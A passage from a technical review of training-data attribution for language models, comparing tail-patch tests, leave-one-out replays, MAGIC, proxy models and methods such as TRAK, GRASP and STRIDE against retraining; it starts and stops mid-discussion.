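The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but Chang and colleagues used Adafactor, an optimizer that divides each entry of the gradient by its typical size. This can change which of two examples ranks higher. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1), example A's is (4, 0) and example B's is (1, 1). The dot products with the query's gradient are 4 for A and 2 for B, so A ranks higher. If the typical sizes of the two entries are 4 and 1, the optimizer turns A's gradient into (1, 0) and B's into (0.25, 1). The dot products are then 1 for A and 1.25 for B, so B ranks higher.

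The C4 version of the gradient product corrects both gradients for typical sizes, whereas the optimizer corrects only the training example's gradient. The C4 version also uses compressed gradients. Passage length is probably a larger problem. Chang and colleagues add up the gradients of all the tokens in a passage, and found that the product often favoured long, irrelevant passages.

Adafactor in its usual form also limits the size of each update. If a step reaches that limit, its effect depends on the gradient's direction, not its length, so dividing the gradient by its length gives a better prediction. This would explain why the gradient cosine did so much better, at +1.95%. Chang and colleagues were somewhat surprised that this kind of normalization improved the tail-patch score, and they attribute the improvement to reduced noise.

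The test favours gradient methods because they estimate how a small change to the finished weights affects the query, and the test makes such a change and measures its effect. BM25 doesn't use the model at all. TrackStar's lead over BM25 is therefore good evidence that its gradient calculation works on an 8-billion-parameter model, but weak evidence that it would also beat BM25 in a comparison based on retraining. A gradient method can still do badly on the test, though. TRAK uses gradients too, and training on the examples it ranked highest slightly lowered the answers' probabilities.

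### One example at a time or a whole batch

Some researchers take a single training step on all the top-ranked examples together. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* uses the top 128 examples as one batch and measures the change in log-probability. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) use the top 10, 20 or 50 and report the gain over a step on random examples.

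For plain gradient descent, the two versions agree to first order. The gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, so one step on 10 examples lowers the query's loss by

η × (1/10) × Σ ∇f(q)ᵀ∇L(zₖ),

which is also the average effect of 10 separate steps. With an optimizer such as Adafactor, they can differ. If the optimizer limits the size of each update, every example in a separate step may get a full-sized update, while in a batch the examples with large gradients dominate.

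Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, also use one step for the whole batch, and they report the absolute change in likelihood relative to its original value:

τ = |p(before) − p(after)| / p(before).

Taking the absolute value gives examples that make the query less likely as much weight as examples that make it more likely. This is reasonable for finding anything strongly connected to the query, but less suitable for finding the documents that led the model to produce a particular sentence.

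### Adding a document and removing one

A tail-patch step adds a document at the end of training. Retraining without the document removes it from the data that formed the model. The two effects can be very different:

| The document | Effect of removing it from pretraining | Effect of an extra step at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Is the only source of a fact the model knows well | Large | Small, because the model has little left to learn from it |
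| Is one of ten near-copies about a fact the model is unsure of | Small | Possibly large |
| Was never in the training data | None | Possibly large |

Chang and colleagues' Wikipedia test is close to the case in the last row, because its sentences came from a separate dataset, not from the C4 passages they trained the model on. The test shows which sentences would change the model if it were trained on them now, but not which ones influenced it during its original training.

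The tail-patch test also differs from pretraining in the passage's weight and timing. During pretraining, a C4 passage shared each of its updates with 1,023 others, and the model then went through many more steps that could weaken or reinforce the passage's effect. In the tail-patch test, the passage is the only one in the update, and the measurement follows immediately. Replaying training from an earlier checkpoint would restore some of the original timing, but it takes many more steps.

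*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same influential examples in fine-tuning. It also cites recent findings that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering data in language models. A method that does well on a test of added data therefore needs separate evidence before anyone uses it to choose data to remove.

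### A check against retraining

Berdoz and colleagues provide some of that evidence, using models small enough to retrain. They trained two GPT-2-style models from scratch, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and one on 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books. They don't give the number of parameters. The queries are passages the models generated.

Their attribution method, DABGO, reverses the usual procedure. It trains one copy of the model to make the query more likely and another to make it less likely, with 10 steps each. It then ranks training examples by how much their losses differ between the two copies. These are the tail-patch scores for the top 20 examples, as percentage changes in likelihood:

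| Method | Wikipedia | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 8.9 | 42.8 |
| TrackStar | 10.3 | 60.6 |
| BM25 | 68.3 | 104.4 |
| Gecko | 14.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 76.7 | 470.7 |

The changes look large because they refer to the likelihood of a whole passage. A 470.7% increase makes a 100-token passage 5.7 times as likely, but makes each token only about 1.8% more likely on average.

DABGO has a built-in advantage on this test. To first order, the same gradient product determines how much a step on the query changes a training example's loss and how much a step on that example changes the query's loss. DABGO rescales the gradients differently, but like the test's score, it uses the absolute value of the change.

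Retraining is a more independent test. For the Gutenberg model, Berdoz and colleagues removed the top 20, 50 or 100 examples chosen by each of the four attribution methods, retrained from scratch, and measured the loss on four generated passages. With one run for each combination of passage, method and number of examples removed, this would take 48 retrained models. They report that removing DABGO's choices consistently raised the loss more than removing the other methods' choices, and conclude that the tail-patch score is a meaningful substitute for retraining.

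The result is encouraging, but the test is small. The two measures agree on the best of four methods, which would happen one time in four even if they were unrelated. Berdoz and colleagues don't report using several seeds, so seed noise could account for some of the differences between methods. The retraining test also has no control that removes random examples. Such a control matters because the original model generated the queries, and any other model, even one trained on the same data with a new seed, would probably assign them lower probability.

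Removing an example also leaves nearly all of its text in the training set. Berdoz and colleagues cut the books into 256-token blocks that start every 128 tokens, so each block shares its first half with the previous block and its second half with the next. A method has to rank several neighbouring blocks highly to remove a passage completely, so it can score better on the retraining test partly because it chooses neighbouring blocks together.

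Berdoz and colleagues' tail-patch results also conflict with Chang and colleagues' results. BM25 clearly beats TrackStar on both datasets, and on Wikipedia TrackStar is barely better than random. Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of TrackStar that adapts to a specific task, but this can't be the whole explanation, since a version without that part still scored twice as high as BM25 in Chang and colleagues' Wikipedia test. The queries may matter more, because a small model that generates whole sentences can repeat phrases from its training data, which makes the source easy to find by matching words. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a similar conflict, with BM25 ahead of gradient methods on some other benchmarks and behind on others.

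Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compare tail-patch scores with the LDS in *LoRIF*. Across most of the methods they tested, a higher tail-patch score went with a higher LDS, although they stress that the two measure different things. The exception was representation similarity, which doesn't use gradients. This suggests that the tail-patch score is more reliable for comparing gradient methods with each other than with other kinds of methods.

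LoRIF, like LoGra, is a gradient method, but it is designed to store gradients in less space. On Apertus-70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model, Li and colleagues report tail-patch scores for LoRIF up to 2.2 times those of LoGra. The tail-patch test has the most support when it is used to compare gradient methods, but that support comes from models small enough to retrain.

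## Replaying one training run without an example

The tail-patch test adds a document at the end of training. A replay goes back to the step where the model originally saw the document, leaves it out, and repeats the rest of the run unchanged. Researchers call the resulting change in the model's output on the query "trajectory-specific leave-one-out."

Suppose training takes T steps and example z is in the batch at step s. Write θ_T for the final weights and θ′_T for the final weights when the update at step s leaves out z. The score is

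f(q; θ′_T) − f(q; θ_T).

If f is the loss, a positive score means that z helped. The initial weights, the learning rates, the dropout and all the other batches stay the same, and the batch at step s is missing only z. Deleting z from the dataset and restarting the training script with the same seed would usually change the other batches too, because the script would shuffle the shorter dataset into a different order.

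*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) credits Satoshi Hara and colleagues with the idea of removing an example z from a particular training step instead of from the whole dataset. If training makes several passes over the data, the experimenter has to choose whether to remove one appearance of z or all of them. Only removing all of them shows how the run would have gone if the model had never seen z.

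### Seed noise and cost

In the earlier notation, a run's output is F(S) + ε(S, ξ), an average over seeds plus the deviation of this particular run. Writing D∖z for the data without z, the replay measures

[F(D∖z) − F(D)] + [ε(D∖z, ξ) − ε(D, ξ)].

The first bracket is z's average effect over seeds. If the two runs had different seeds, the second bracket would be random noise, usually large enough to hide the first. In a replay both runs share the seed ξ, so the second bracket is a fixed number, and repeating the replay gives the same answer. There is no noise to average out or to attenuate the score of a method that predicts this run. The replay's answer still includes the nonzero second bracket, which is the part of z's effect specific to this run.

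The two runs are identical until step s, so the replay can start from the last checkpoint before it. If examples are equally likely to appear anywhere in the run and the developer saved k evenly spaced checkpoints, counting the initial weights as one, the average cost is

C × (1/2 + 1/(2k)),

where C is the cost of the full run. With 10 checkpoints this is 55% of a run. With many checkpoints it approaches half, about what each PBRF took in the 2022 experiments.

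To replay a run, a checkpoint must hold the optimizer's state as well as the weights. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every parameter, so a checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 84 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. The replay also needs the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator, which outsiders rarely have.

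Even the developer may not be able to reproduce a run exactly. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that rounding and the unpredictable order of operations on a GPU also affect replays, though they found these errors small in experiments on models of up to 1 billion parameters. A sensible check is to replay the run once with nothing removed and see whether it ends at the original weights.

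A replay also assumes that the later training data would have been the same without z. This holds for a fixed collection of web text, but not when the model generates some of its own training data, as in reinforcement learning, because removing an early example can change what the model later produces and learns from.

### A test on three language models

The largest model in a published replay test has 7 billion parameters, but the run was very short. In their paper on *dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) further trained the released GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B models on 512 sequences of 128 tokens from WikiText-2. One pass over these sequences in batches of 32 takes 16 updates.

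They then picked 50 of the 512 sequences at random and repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different one of the 50 each time. For each of 64 held-out queries, they computed the Spearman correlation between a method's scores for the 50 sequences and the measured changes in loss, then averaged the correlations over the queries. Removing one sequence changes the loss very little, so they used full 32-bit arithmetic, turned off a faster but less precise GPU mode, and disabled dropout.

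In this table, each cell gives the correlation and the time to attribute all 64 queries on one GPU. A dash means that the method didn't fit the hardware budget or couldn't run with the model's trainer:

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845, 1,137 s | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762, 28 s | 0.639, 103 s | 0.633, 170 s |
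| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680, 10 s | 0.526, 51 s | 0.437, 73 s |
| MAGIC | 0.833, 1,265 s | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773, 846 s | 0.275, 28,026 s | – |
| EK-FAC, dattri-LLM version | 0.664, 17 s | 0.434, 447 s | 0.402, 3,444 s |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.699, 15 s | 0.420, 50 s | 0.303, 126 s |
| EK-FAC, Bergson version | 0.681, 171 s | 0.432, 4,560 s | – |
| TrackStar | 0.523, 34 s | 0.332, 289 s | 0.374, 368 s |

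On GPT-2, throughput ranges from 6.4 queries per second for the smallest version of AdamW-influence to 0.05 for MAGIC. These rates leave out the time taken by the original training and the 50 replays.

AdamW-influence, which Deng and colleagues introduced, estimates how the effect of removing an example propagates through later AdamW updates. The smaller versions use only some entries of each gradient, with ten random selections per layer. Three of the library's five developers also helped create the method, so independent confirmation of its lead would be useful. With 50 sequences and one seed per model, the gap between 0.845 and 0.833 is too small to distinguish AdamW-influence from MAGIC.

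Liu and colleagues also present the OLMo-3-7B run as evidence that their library, dattri-LLM, works with an existing training pipeline, because it recorded the gradients while OLMo's own training software ran unmodified. This engineering result does not depend on the correlations in the OLMo column. Those five correlations, the highest of which is 0.633, are the evidence of accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model.

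None of these runs replays the pretraining of a large model. Each OLMo run covers about 65,000 tokens, and all 51 runs together take roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 1/600,000 of the pretraining budget in the 7-billion-parameter example. Every sequence is at most 15 updates from the end of the run.

Longer runs are probably harder to predict. On small image networks, Deng and colleagues found that AdamW-influence matched replays almost perfectly for examples near the end of training and less well for earlier ones. In a simple network trained on handwritten digits, raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.001 also lowered the correlation from 0.786 to 0.205. Pretraining combines long runs with fairly high learning rates, so the correlations in the table may well be higher than any of these methods would achieve there.

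### MAGIC

MAGIC estimates the effect of every training example on one query by differentiating through the whole run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each example i a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 is ordinary training and a weight of 0 removes the example. With the seed and data order fixed, the query output f is a function of these weights alone, and near the original run

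f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ βᵢ (wᵢ − 1),

where βᵢ is the derivative of f with respect to wᵢ. The predicted effect of removing example i is therefore −βᵢ.

The algorithm computes the derivatives by going backwards through training:

1. Start with the gradient of the query output at the final weights.
2. Load the weights, optimizer state and batch from the previous step.
3. Work out how the weight of each example in that batch affected the output through this step, and add the result to the example's score.
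4. Convert the gradient into a gradient with respect to the earlier state, and repeat from step 2 until the start of training.

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, which in practice takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model. Each pass estimates the effect of every example on that query, while a replay gives the effect of one example on every query. Which method needs less compute therefore depends on the number of examples and queries. For 100 examples and one query, replays take as much compute as about 50 training runs, and MAGIC takes as much as 3 to 5. For 10 examples and 100 queries, replays take the equivalent of about 5 runs and MAGIC 300 to 500.

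Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's predictions by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining with the same seed. The LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with LoRA, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the effects correctly, which the LDS doesn't measure. Its accuracy fell as the removed share rose to 20%, because the formula is a linear approximation. As in the Bergson benchmark, the shared seed favours MAGIC, but the result shows that one run's response to small deletions can be highly predictable.

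This depends on the training procedure being smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivatives only slightly. If halving a document's weight raised the query loss by 0.01 and removing the document lowered it by 0.30, no straight line could describe the document's effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. For those, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest either modifying the procedure or training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. Neither is ideal for an audit, because the first attributes the behavior of a model that the developer didn't release, and the second ignores the data from the first few hundred steps.

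Whether a small change in the weights shrinks or grows during later training depends on the curvature of the loss. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each later step multiplies the change by about 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature in the direction of the change. If η is 0.1 and h is 1, the change shrinks by 10% per step and is below 1% of its original size after 50 steps. If h is instead −0.05, the change grows by 0.5% per step and is about 147 times its original size after 1,000 steps.

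Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, saw this kind of growth when they applied MAGIC to small language models trained from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. In a model with 86 million parameters, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as it was carried back through 30,518 steps. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, while the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3 × 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the gradient fixed the overflow but did not make the scores accurate. The LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, each measured on 12 subsets.

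MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues continued training a 152-million-parameter model from four checkpoints, for 100 steps each, and scored only the data in those steps. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four and at least 0.99 in three. On the smaller model, the LDS was −0.08 for one 400-step stretch, although its batches were also smaller. MAGIC's near-perfect scores have so far held for fine-tuning and short continuations, but not for a full pretraining run.

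### Paired pretraining runs

Actual replays measure the effect instead of predicting it, so they don't depend on smoothness. In *Learned, Then Lost* (August 2026), Speck and Shepard published such measurements for complete pretraining runs. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, with four versions of the run for each of eight seeds. Each of the 32 runs took 9.8 hours.

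The four versions differ in one row of one batch. At step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate peaks, three of them replace one of the batch's 256 rows with a fixed text that contains a 194-token passage. The first passage is about Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr in the Beatles and whose name appears four times in the training data. The second is about Gizmo Harrington, an invented Beatles pianist, and the third is random characters. The fourth version, the twin, keeps the original row. Speck and Shepard confirmed that all four versions had exactly the same weights at step 199. Their experiment replaces a row instead of leaving one out, but the comparison works the same way.

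The models learned the passages from a single exposure. Fifty steps later, loss on the Harrington passage was 0.039 lower in the model that had seen it than in the model that had seen the Nicol passage instead. The corresponding difference for the Nicol passage was 0.044. Each difference had the same sign for all eight seeds.

At the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either difference. For the Harrington passage, this result is good evidence of forgetting, since the experiment would probably have detected any final difference above 0.025. For the Nicol passage, the detection threshold was 0.079, so the original difference of 0.044 could have persisted in full without being detected.

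The replacement still moved the weights a long way. By the end of training, the distance between an altered model and its twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds. Most of that movement had no obvious effect on behaviour. When Speck and Shepard blended the weights of two models in varying proportions, the loss rose by up to 4.93 for models with different seeds, but by only 0.15 for an altered model and its twin. A small rise suggests the two models are variants of the same solution.

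How far the weights moved hardly depended on the text, and the distances for random characters and the Beatles passages were within 2% of each other. The gap in training loss between altered models and their twins also followed almost the same path for all three texts, rising to about 0.01 around step 300 and then falling to about 0.0015.

This experiment used one model size, one injection step and one pair of readable passages. The injection came at step 200, which left more than 9,000 steps for the passage's effect to fade. A document from the last few hundred steps could have a much clearer effect on the finished model.

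### An accident of one run

These results support the objection that, if training amplifies any small disturbance, the effect a replay measures for a document may have little to do with what the document says. For example, removing a cake recipe could change a model's answer about a battle only because the removal slightly changes every later update.

Lee and colleagues found direct evidence that effects differ between runs. They scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated between runs (−0.01 to 0.09). Within each run, the scores predicted the results of retraining on that run's own path. So a block can be among the most helpful in one run and unimportant in another, and both findings can be correct.

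Ilyas and Engstrom reply that people often want to know about a specific model. An auditor who investigates a harmful answer is asking about the model that gave it, which came from one training run. Removing a certain document might have changed that model's answer even if it would not change the answer of a model trained with another seed. Averaging replays over many seeds gives the average effect of removing the document, but the effect on one model can't be recovered from that average.

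Li and colleagues measured such an average for GPT-2 small. For each of 50 seeds, they fine-tuned one model on all 1,024 training sequences and 50 models that each left out a different sequence, keeping the initialization and batches the same within a seed. Testing 50 sequences this way took 2,550 runs, which is practical only because the runs are so short.

A single replay is convincing evidence if the auditor only wants to know whether this model would have behaved differently without the document. It is weaker evidence that the document taught the model the behaviour, or that removing it would prevent the behaviour in a future run. One replay can't distinguish a document that taught the model something from one whose removal merely disturbed the run.

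As controls, the auditor could run several more replays, each leaving out a different unrelated document from the same batch, and measure how much the result on the query changes. If removing the suspect document changes it no more than removing the others does, there is little reason to blame the suspect's content. Speck and Shepard's experiment shows why controls are useful. At the end of training, one group of altered models differed from their twins by 0.052 on a passage they had never seen, more than either passage's learning effect at step 250. Speck and Shepard attributed this to drift common to all the altered runs. Comparing models that had seen different passages cancelled the drift, which a comparison with the twin alone would have counted as influence.

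Results for whole categories of data may be more stable. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the categories with the most high-impact blocks were much the same across runs, even though the individual blocks changed. They also removed one category at a time and retrained from a checkpoint, using three seeds. Without the worked arithmetic examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after removing the same number of random blocks. The worked examples share the test's format, which probably accounts for part of the drop, but a drop that large is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

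## Small proxy models in place of the large one

A developer who can't retrain the target model can train a much smaller proxy model on the same kind of data. Compute falls faster than model size because a smaller model also needs less text. Chinchilla-optimal training, a common rule, uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with P parameters then takes about 6 × P × 20P = 120P² FLOP, so a proxy with a tenth of the parameters takes a hundredth of the compute. With 70 million parameters, one run on the full dataset takes 5.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. An LDS with 100 random halves of that dataset and five seeds per half would take 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 0.2% of the compute for pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model once.

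People use proxies in two ways. Some retrain the proxy on altered data and treat the results as ground truth for the target model. Others compute attribution scores on the proxy and use them to predict how the target model would respond. Let F_small(S) and F_large(S) be the average outputs of the proxy and the target model after training on subset S, and let G_small(S) be the sum of the scores that an attribution method using only the proxy gives the examples in S. Retraining the proxy works if F_small ranks subsets in nearly the same order as F_large, and computing scores on it works if G_small does. Even if the proxy responds to data exactly as the target model does, its scores can be poor because the attribution method is poor.

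### Ten datasets at several model sizes

In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry trained language models of different sizes on the same 10 datasets and compared their losses. The smallest proxy had 40 million parameters, and the target model had 760 million, the most their academic budget allowed. Six of the datasets were a general web mixture, arXiv papers, books, Wikipedia, Semantic Scholar articles and Markdown files. The other four were web text that selection algorithms had picked, three to improve performance on certain tasks and one to harm it.

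The losses were measured on six test sets. C4 and the Pile are collections of general text, and SQuAD and TriviaQA contain factual questions. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it has to choose the ending that fits a short description.

Each comparison of a proxy with the target model has 10 points, because there is one model per dataset at each size. A 57-million-parameter proxy took 175 times less compute than the target model, and its losses correlated highly with the target's on most test sets. The 40-million-parameter proxy took 370 times less compute, and its losses correlated highly on four test sets but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA. The exact gap between proxy and target is uncertain, because the appendix lists the proxy in the main comparison as having 82 million parameters and taking 85 times less compute.

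Khaddaj and colleagues also compared losses on individual test questions. For the great majority of HellaSwag questions, the 57-million-parameter proxy's loss rose and fell with the target model's as the training dataset changed, but agreement was much more mixed on SQuAD. A proxy that predicts the average loss on a test set can therefore be wrong about the query an auditor cares about. Even in this per-question comparison, the training data changed by a whole dataset at a time.

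On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, some proxies did no better than guessing, yet their losses still tracked the target model's. This is possible because accuracy improves only when the right answer's loss falls below those of the wrong answers. Suppose the right ending has a loss of 3.2 after training on one dataset and 3.0 after training on another, while a wrong ending stays at 2.8. The proxy chooses the wrong ending both times, but the lower loss on the right ending shows that the second dataset was more useful. So a developer should compare a proxy's losses rather than its accuracies.

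### From whole datasets to single examples

Markdown files and novels produce very different language models, so proxies can easily agree with the target model about which dataset is better for a given test. Random halves of one dataset are far more alike. Suppose the target model's loss varies between datasets with a standard deviation of s, and the proxy's loss equals the target's plus an unrelated deviation with a standard deviation of d. The correlation between the two losses is then

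s / √(s² + d²).

If d is 0.02 and the datasets differ widely, with s at 0.5, the correlation is 0.999. If d stays the same but the datasets are random halves, with s at only 0.01, the correlation is 0.45. These numbers are invented. In practice, the disagreement between the models might shrink as the datasets become more alike, and some of it is seed noise, which averaging would reduce. Still, two models can correlate almost perfectly over ten very different datasets and only weakly over random halves.

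With ten points, one unusual dataset can also produce most of a correlation. If nine datasets show no relation between the two models' losses, and the tenth lies five standard deviations above the mean of the others for both models, the correlation over all ten is 0.71.

The difference is even smaller for a single training example. The 760-million-parameter model trained on about 7.5 million texts. By the same rough estimate as for the WikiText-2 chunks, choosing a random half of them would change the loss about √7,500,000 / 2 ≈ 1,400 times as much as removing one text. The proxy may not even have trained on that text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 57-million-parameter model trains on about a thirteenth as much text as the target model, so retraining it could not measure any effect from most of the target's documents.

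A smaller experiment with images comes closer to attribution. Khaddaj and colleagues compared a narrow and a wide version of the image classifier ResNet-18, with 0.7 million and 45 million parameters. For each of four CIFAR-10 test images, they removed either up to 10% of the training images, chosen at random, by TRAK score or by similarity to the test image, or 25%, 50% or 75% of the training images in the test image's class. They then measured each network's margin, which is how strongly it favours the right class, and averaged it over eight runs. Plotted against each other, the two networks' margins lay close to a straight line.

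These changes are all within one dataset, and averaging reduces the seed noise, so this is better evidence for attribution than the ten-dataset comparison. The largest removals may account for much of the agreement, though, because any network will get worse at recognizing cats when it is trained without three quarters of the cat pictures.

Even close agreement between proxy and target wouldn't fix an attribution method's score on the target. If r is the correlation between F_small and F_large, and a method's predictions correlate with F_small at s, their correlation with F_large can be anywhere in the range

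r × s ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)).

For r = 0.95 and s = 0.46, the method's score on the target model can be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.71. If the method's errors are unrelated to the differences between the models, the score is 0.44, almost the same as on the proxy. But a method that uses the proxy's gradients may pick up the proxy's peculiarities, and would then score lower on the target model.

### Attribution scores from a small model

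The main evidence for computing scores on a proxy comes from image classifiers, not language models. Khaddaj and colleagues trained ResNets of many widths on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and computed TRAK scores from eight networks of each width. They used the scores to predict the widest network's outputs after it was retrained on random subsets of the training data. On ImageNet, the widest network's own scores reached an LDS of 0.21, and scores from proxies about 1,000 times smaller reached 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller than the target.

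A tenth of the LDS is a small loss for such a large saving, but the LDS was low to begin with. TRAK may capture only fairly crude effects, such as which training images resemble the query, and networks of almost any size could learn those. Khaddaj and colleagues blame the low scores on the limits of current methods and on randomness in retraining, and they warn that a better attribution method might depend more on the proxy's size. They also used μP, a parameterization that lets the same training settings work at every width. A proxy with poorly chosen settings, such as a bad learning rate, might do worse.

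To test data selection for language models, they computed TRAK scores on proxies with 125 to 760 million parameters. They used the scores to choose training text for a 760-million-parameter model from a pool of 160 billion tokens, aiming for higher accuracy on SQuAD and LAMBADA. The chosen text beat a random selection at every proxy size, but the gain shrank once the proxy's training compute fell below about a quarter of the target model's.

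Training the proxy is only a small part of the cost, because TRAK needs a gradient for each of the 80 million texts in the pool. These are the estimates for one set of scores:

| Proxy | Training, FLOP | Computing scores, FLOP | Total relative to 760M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.16 |
| 350M | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.46 |
| 760M | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 1.00 |

The 350-million-parameter proxy takes 4.4 times less compute to train than the target model, but the total falls by a factor of only 2.2. The saving without a loss of quality was therefore far smaller than the image results might suggest. Data selection is also an imprecise test of attribution, because a selection can raise accuracy by including generally better text, even if many individual scores are wrong.

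### Architecture and size

An outsider may have to choose a proxy without knowing exactly how the target model was built. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, trained a range of proxies on the target model's data and computed TRAK scores on them. They checked the scores against 50 copies of the target model, each retrained on a random subset. The targets were a ResNet-9 that tells cats from dogs, a transformer that generates music, and GPT-2 on WikiText-2:

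| Target model | Proxy | Parameters relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same as target | 1.00 | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9 | Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.277 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| ResNet-9 | Simple convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same as target | 1.00 | 0.458 |
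| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 |
| GPT-2 | Same as target | 1.00 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.104 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy should belong to the target model's architecture family, and that this matters more than its size. Their clearest comparison is between the deeper ResNet-9 and ResNet-18, which have almost the same number of parameters but score 0.277 and 0.099. However, ResNet-18 is also a ResNet, and it did worse than both a simple convolutional network and TinyResNet, which has about 150 times fewer parameters. So finer details of the design, or how well the proxy trains, must also matter.

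A bigger proxy isn't necessarily better. The music model with nine layers did much worse than the one with three. The GPT-2 results show a clear effect of size, but they don't compare architectures, because every text proxy was a transformer. The smallest proxy, with 3% of GPT-2's parameters, lost 38% of the LDS, while the ImageNet proxies lost 10% despite a far greater reduction in size.

An outsider who can query the target model can also train the proxy to imitate its outputs, a technique called distillation. In these experiments, distillation brought the proxies' outputs closer to the target model's but hardly changed the LDS. TRAK depends on gradients, and two models' gradients on the same text can point in different directions even when their outputs are similar.

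Even before any fine-tuning on WikiText-2, the pretrained GPT-2 produced TRAK scores with an LDS of 0.182. Scores from the fine-tuned model reached 0.161 in the same comparison and 0.169 in the table above, so differences of about 0.01 probably mean little. If a model that never trained on these texts can predict their effects as well as one that did, TRAK is probably detecting general relations between texts. Models of many sizes could learn such relations, which would help explain why proxies do so well. But the success of proxies in these tests would then be weak evidence that they can predict effects peculiar to the target model.

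### Retraining small language models on subsets of pretraining data

In 2026, two projects used small language models to compute an LDS for pretraining data, instead of relying on fine-tuning. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) retrained a 50-million-parameter model on subsets of a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text. For SciQ, a set of science questions, they used 50 subsets. If each run made at most one pass over the pool, the 50 runs together took no more than 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

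Their attribution method, GRASP, tries to account for redundancy. It predicts the benefit of training on subset S as

Σ aᵢ − λ ‖Σ uᵢ‖²,

where aᵢ is the estimated benefit of example i to the query, uᵢ is the direction in which the example pushes the weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a text has a benefit of 1 and a push of length 1, and λ is 0.1. One copy is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Two copies are worth 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, less than twice as much, because they push in the same direction. The working version replaces the full weight changes with short summaries of the model's internal state and prediction errors, and splits the penalty into several parts.

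Averaged over five test sets, the correlations with the retrained models' losses were 0.361 for GRASP, 0.174 for TracIn, 0.118 for TRAK and 0.051 for BM25. Min and colleagues computed these correlations from the loss on each whole test set. On SciQ, GRASP scored 0.424 this way but only 0.224 when they computed an LDS for each question and averaged the results, so the whole-test-set correlations aren't comparable with most LDS values. When they retrained on 30 of the SciQ subsets with three seeds, GRASP averaged 0.414 and TRAK 0.235, so seed noise is unlikely to explain GRASP's lead.

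It is less clear why GRASP leads. Without the penalty, its average fell to 0.086. But when Min and colleagues randomly swapped the similarities between pairs of texts, so that the penalty no longer reflected which texts were redundant, GRASP still scored 0.237. Knowing which texts are redundant therefore accounts for only part of the gain. The score also depends on how they weighted the parts of the penalty. On SciQ, GRASP scored 0.333 with weights chosen on a logical-reasoning task and 0.420 with weights chosen on SciQ itself.

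The researchers then used GRASP to select training text for a 1-billion-parameter model. Its loss on other web text was 2.942, compared with 2.964 for a model trained on randomly selected text. As they point out, this comparison doesn't test whether GRASP can predict the effects of retraining at that size.

Dagli and colleagues computed an LDS at four larger sizes for STRIDE, which makes its predictions without using gradients from the language model's weights. STRIDE divides the training data into overlapping subsets and learns a small correction to the frozen model's outputs for each one. The correction makes the texts in the subset more likely and leaves predictions on other texts nearly unchanged. To attribute a query, STRIDE applies every correction and records how much each one lowers the query's loss. It then looks for a short list of influential examples that would explain those changes,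 by minimizing

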